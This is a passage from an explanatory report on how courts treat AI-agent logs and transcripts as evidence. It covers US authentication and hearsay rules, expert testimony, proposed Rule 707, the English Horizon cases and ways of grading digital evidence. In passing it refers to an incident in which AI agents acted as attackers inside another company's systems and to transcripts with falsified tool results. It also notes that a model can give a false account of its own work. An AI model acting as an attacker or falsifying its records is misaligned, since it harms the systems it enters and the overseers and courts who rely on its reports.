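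The wholesaler may not need to bring a witness to court to show that the log is genuine. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person, such as one of the storage company's engineers, can certify in writing that the system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), an examiner can certify a copy by comparing its hash with the original's. The wholesaler must notify the other side, which can challenge the certificate. The other side can also accept that the log is genuine and still argue that an entry is wrong.

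The next possible objection is hearsay, a statement made outside court and used to prove that what it asserts is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does to assert something, so courts have generally not treated automatic machine records as hearsay. But an agent's transcript also contains text that people wrote. The wholesaler would need an exception to the hearsay rule to use a supplier's email as proof of a claim made in the email.

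The best-known exception, Rule 803(6), covers records that a business routinely makes at the time of the events, unless the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances make them untrustworthy. An opponent of the July transcripts could point to the falsified tool results. A report written after an incident for use in a lawsuit would usually fall outside the exception because it is not a routine record.

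The hearsay rule may not exclude an agent's reasoning, because no person wrote it. But the reasoning can be wrong or misleading in the same way as a person's statement, and nobody can cross-examine the instance that produced it.

#### Expert evidence

A jury could not make sense of millions of tokens without help, so most cases about agents will need an expert. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Judges often consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong, which are two of the "Daubert" factors, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case.

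Among the July findings, the dates of the agents' actions would meet this standard more easily than the count of about 700 attackers. Wijk and colleagues tested their dating method and published the errors. The count came from an AI model's search, and nobody measured how many attackers the search missed or wrongly included.

Redaction could be a bigger problem in court than in a public report. An opposing expert could not test the final estimate of activity lost in container resets without seeing the reasoning that OpenAI redacted, so a judge might exclude the estimate. A court can sometimes solve this with a protective order, which lets the other side's experts see confidential material without making it public.

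### Proposed Rule 707

A party can try to avoid Rule 702 by presenting an AI model's analysis without an expert. According to The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), that party usually has to show only that the analysis is relevant and authentic. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require the machine's output to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness.

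The model's count of 700 is the clearest example from the July incident. If a party offered it on its own, Rule 707 would require the judge to examine how reliable it was. An ordinary server log is more like a measurement than an opinion, so it should normally fall outside the rule. But The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that an association of trial lawyers fears courts would also apply the rule to familiar evidence such as location data and security footage.

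Others object that a litigant with little money might have to hire an expert to explain a complex system, and that the supplier of a commercial analysis tool might refuse to reveal its error rates or training data. The Justice Department, which cast the only vote against publishing the draft in 2025, argues that existing rules are enough. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". Her wording would make it clearer that the rule concerns a model's analysis rather than every record a computer makes.

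Rule 707 was not in force in December 2026 and may never be. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposal. In June, the committee above it sent the draft back for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years away.

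The committee had surveyed nearly 1,000 judges and scheduled a symposium for October, according to *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that the committee had intended AI-generated evidence to face the stricter test of Rule 702 instead of Rule 901(b)(9). Without Rule 707, a party can still use Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate a model's output.

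Rule 707 also wouldn't help if a party denied using AI, for example after asking a model to write a false transcript and presenting it as genuine. The committee has considered a separate amendment to Rule 901 for AI-generated fakes but has not adopted it. For now, judges have to apply the ordinary, fairly low threshold for authenticity.

### England after the Horizon cases

English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors in criminal cases had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament removed that requirement, and the presumption applied again.

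The Post Office Horizon cases are the best-known example of what can go wrong. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, an accounting system for Post Office branches. When it showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that the system had faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

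In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had failed to disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

A subpostmaster could have defeated the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence. The presumption therefore placed the burden on the people least able to meet it. Anyone accused on the basis of an AI company's logs could face the same difficulty.

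The presumption is also of limited use in cases involving an AI agent, because proof that a computer was working would not establish who acted or whether a model's account of its work was true. In the wholesaler example, the storage company's computer worked correctly when it recorded the clerk's account name, but the clerk had not opened the file. A language model can likewise produce a false account of its work without any malfunction.

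In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. Anyone relying on the presumption should check whether the law has changed since.

### How to state uncertainty

An expert who has to explain the strength of digital evidence can use a scale that the forensic researcher Eoghan Casey published in 2002. It grades a finding by the number of sources, how well they agree and how hard they would be to tamper with:

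| Grade | Evidence | Casey's description |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable, for example because entries are missing or there are signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Sources that are harder to tamper with, but too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
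| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties such as clock errors | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamperproof, or statistically very secure | Certain |

The grades below are ours, for three findings about the July incident.

The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the attackers rates C2 on Casey's scale because it depends on a single log, OpenAI's record of which model ran in each test. OpenAI sells Sol but not the research model, so it had a commercial interest in the answer. There is no sign that it altered the log, but outsiders have nothing to compare it with. A hash chain could have raised the grade to C4, but that would be too high if the log had named the wrong model from the start, because Casey's scale mainly addresses tampering, not whether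 a record was true when the software wrote it.

**Two independent logs that agree are rated C4.** OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's logs both show the agents inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The companies kept these records on different machines and had different interests, so the records are unlikely to share the same error. The finding would reach C5 if both companies had protected their logs before the attack.

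**C3 is an inference across a gap in the records.** A risky experiment on 9 July may have crashed the seven agents that stopped running within five minutes of one another. No record shows the crash itself, and the agents' stop times are approximate. A careful report would call this explanation possible and list the other faults that could have stopped the agents.

#### Using a likelihood ratio

Casey's grades are not probabilities. If an expert has suitable data, a likelihood ratio is more precise.

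Suppose the storage company's log shows someone using the clerk's login to open 40 files in ten seconds. In tests, the wholesaler's agent works this fast in 50% of runs, while people do so in 0.1% of sessions. This speed is therefore 500 times as likely if the agent was using the login as if a person was (0.50 / 0.001 = 500). The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 guidance describes a ratio between 100 and 1,000 as "moderately strong support".

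The expert should say that the evidence is 500 times as likely if the agent opened the files as if the clerk did, not that the agent is 500 times as likely as the clerk to have opened them. If the other evidence made the clerk 50 times as likely as the agent, the combined odds would be only 10 to 1 in favour of the agent, a probability of about 91%.

Two logs that each give a ratio of 20 give a combined ratio of 400 only if they are independent. If the storage company's software had copied its entry from the wholesaler's, the combined ratio would still be 20.

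The choice of alternative explanation matters just as much. Seven agents stopping within five minutes is much more likely if the experiment crashed them than if they stopped separately by coincidence. But if a machine fault was just as likely to stop them all at that moment, the likelihood ratio between the experiment and the fault is 1, and the timing doesn't help show which was the cause.
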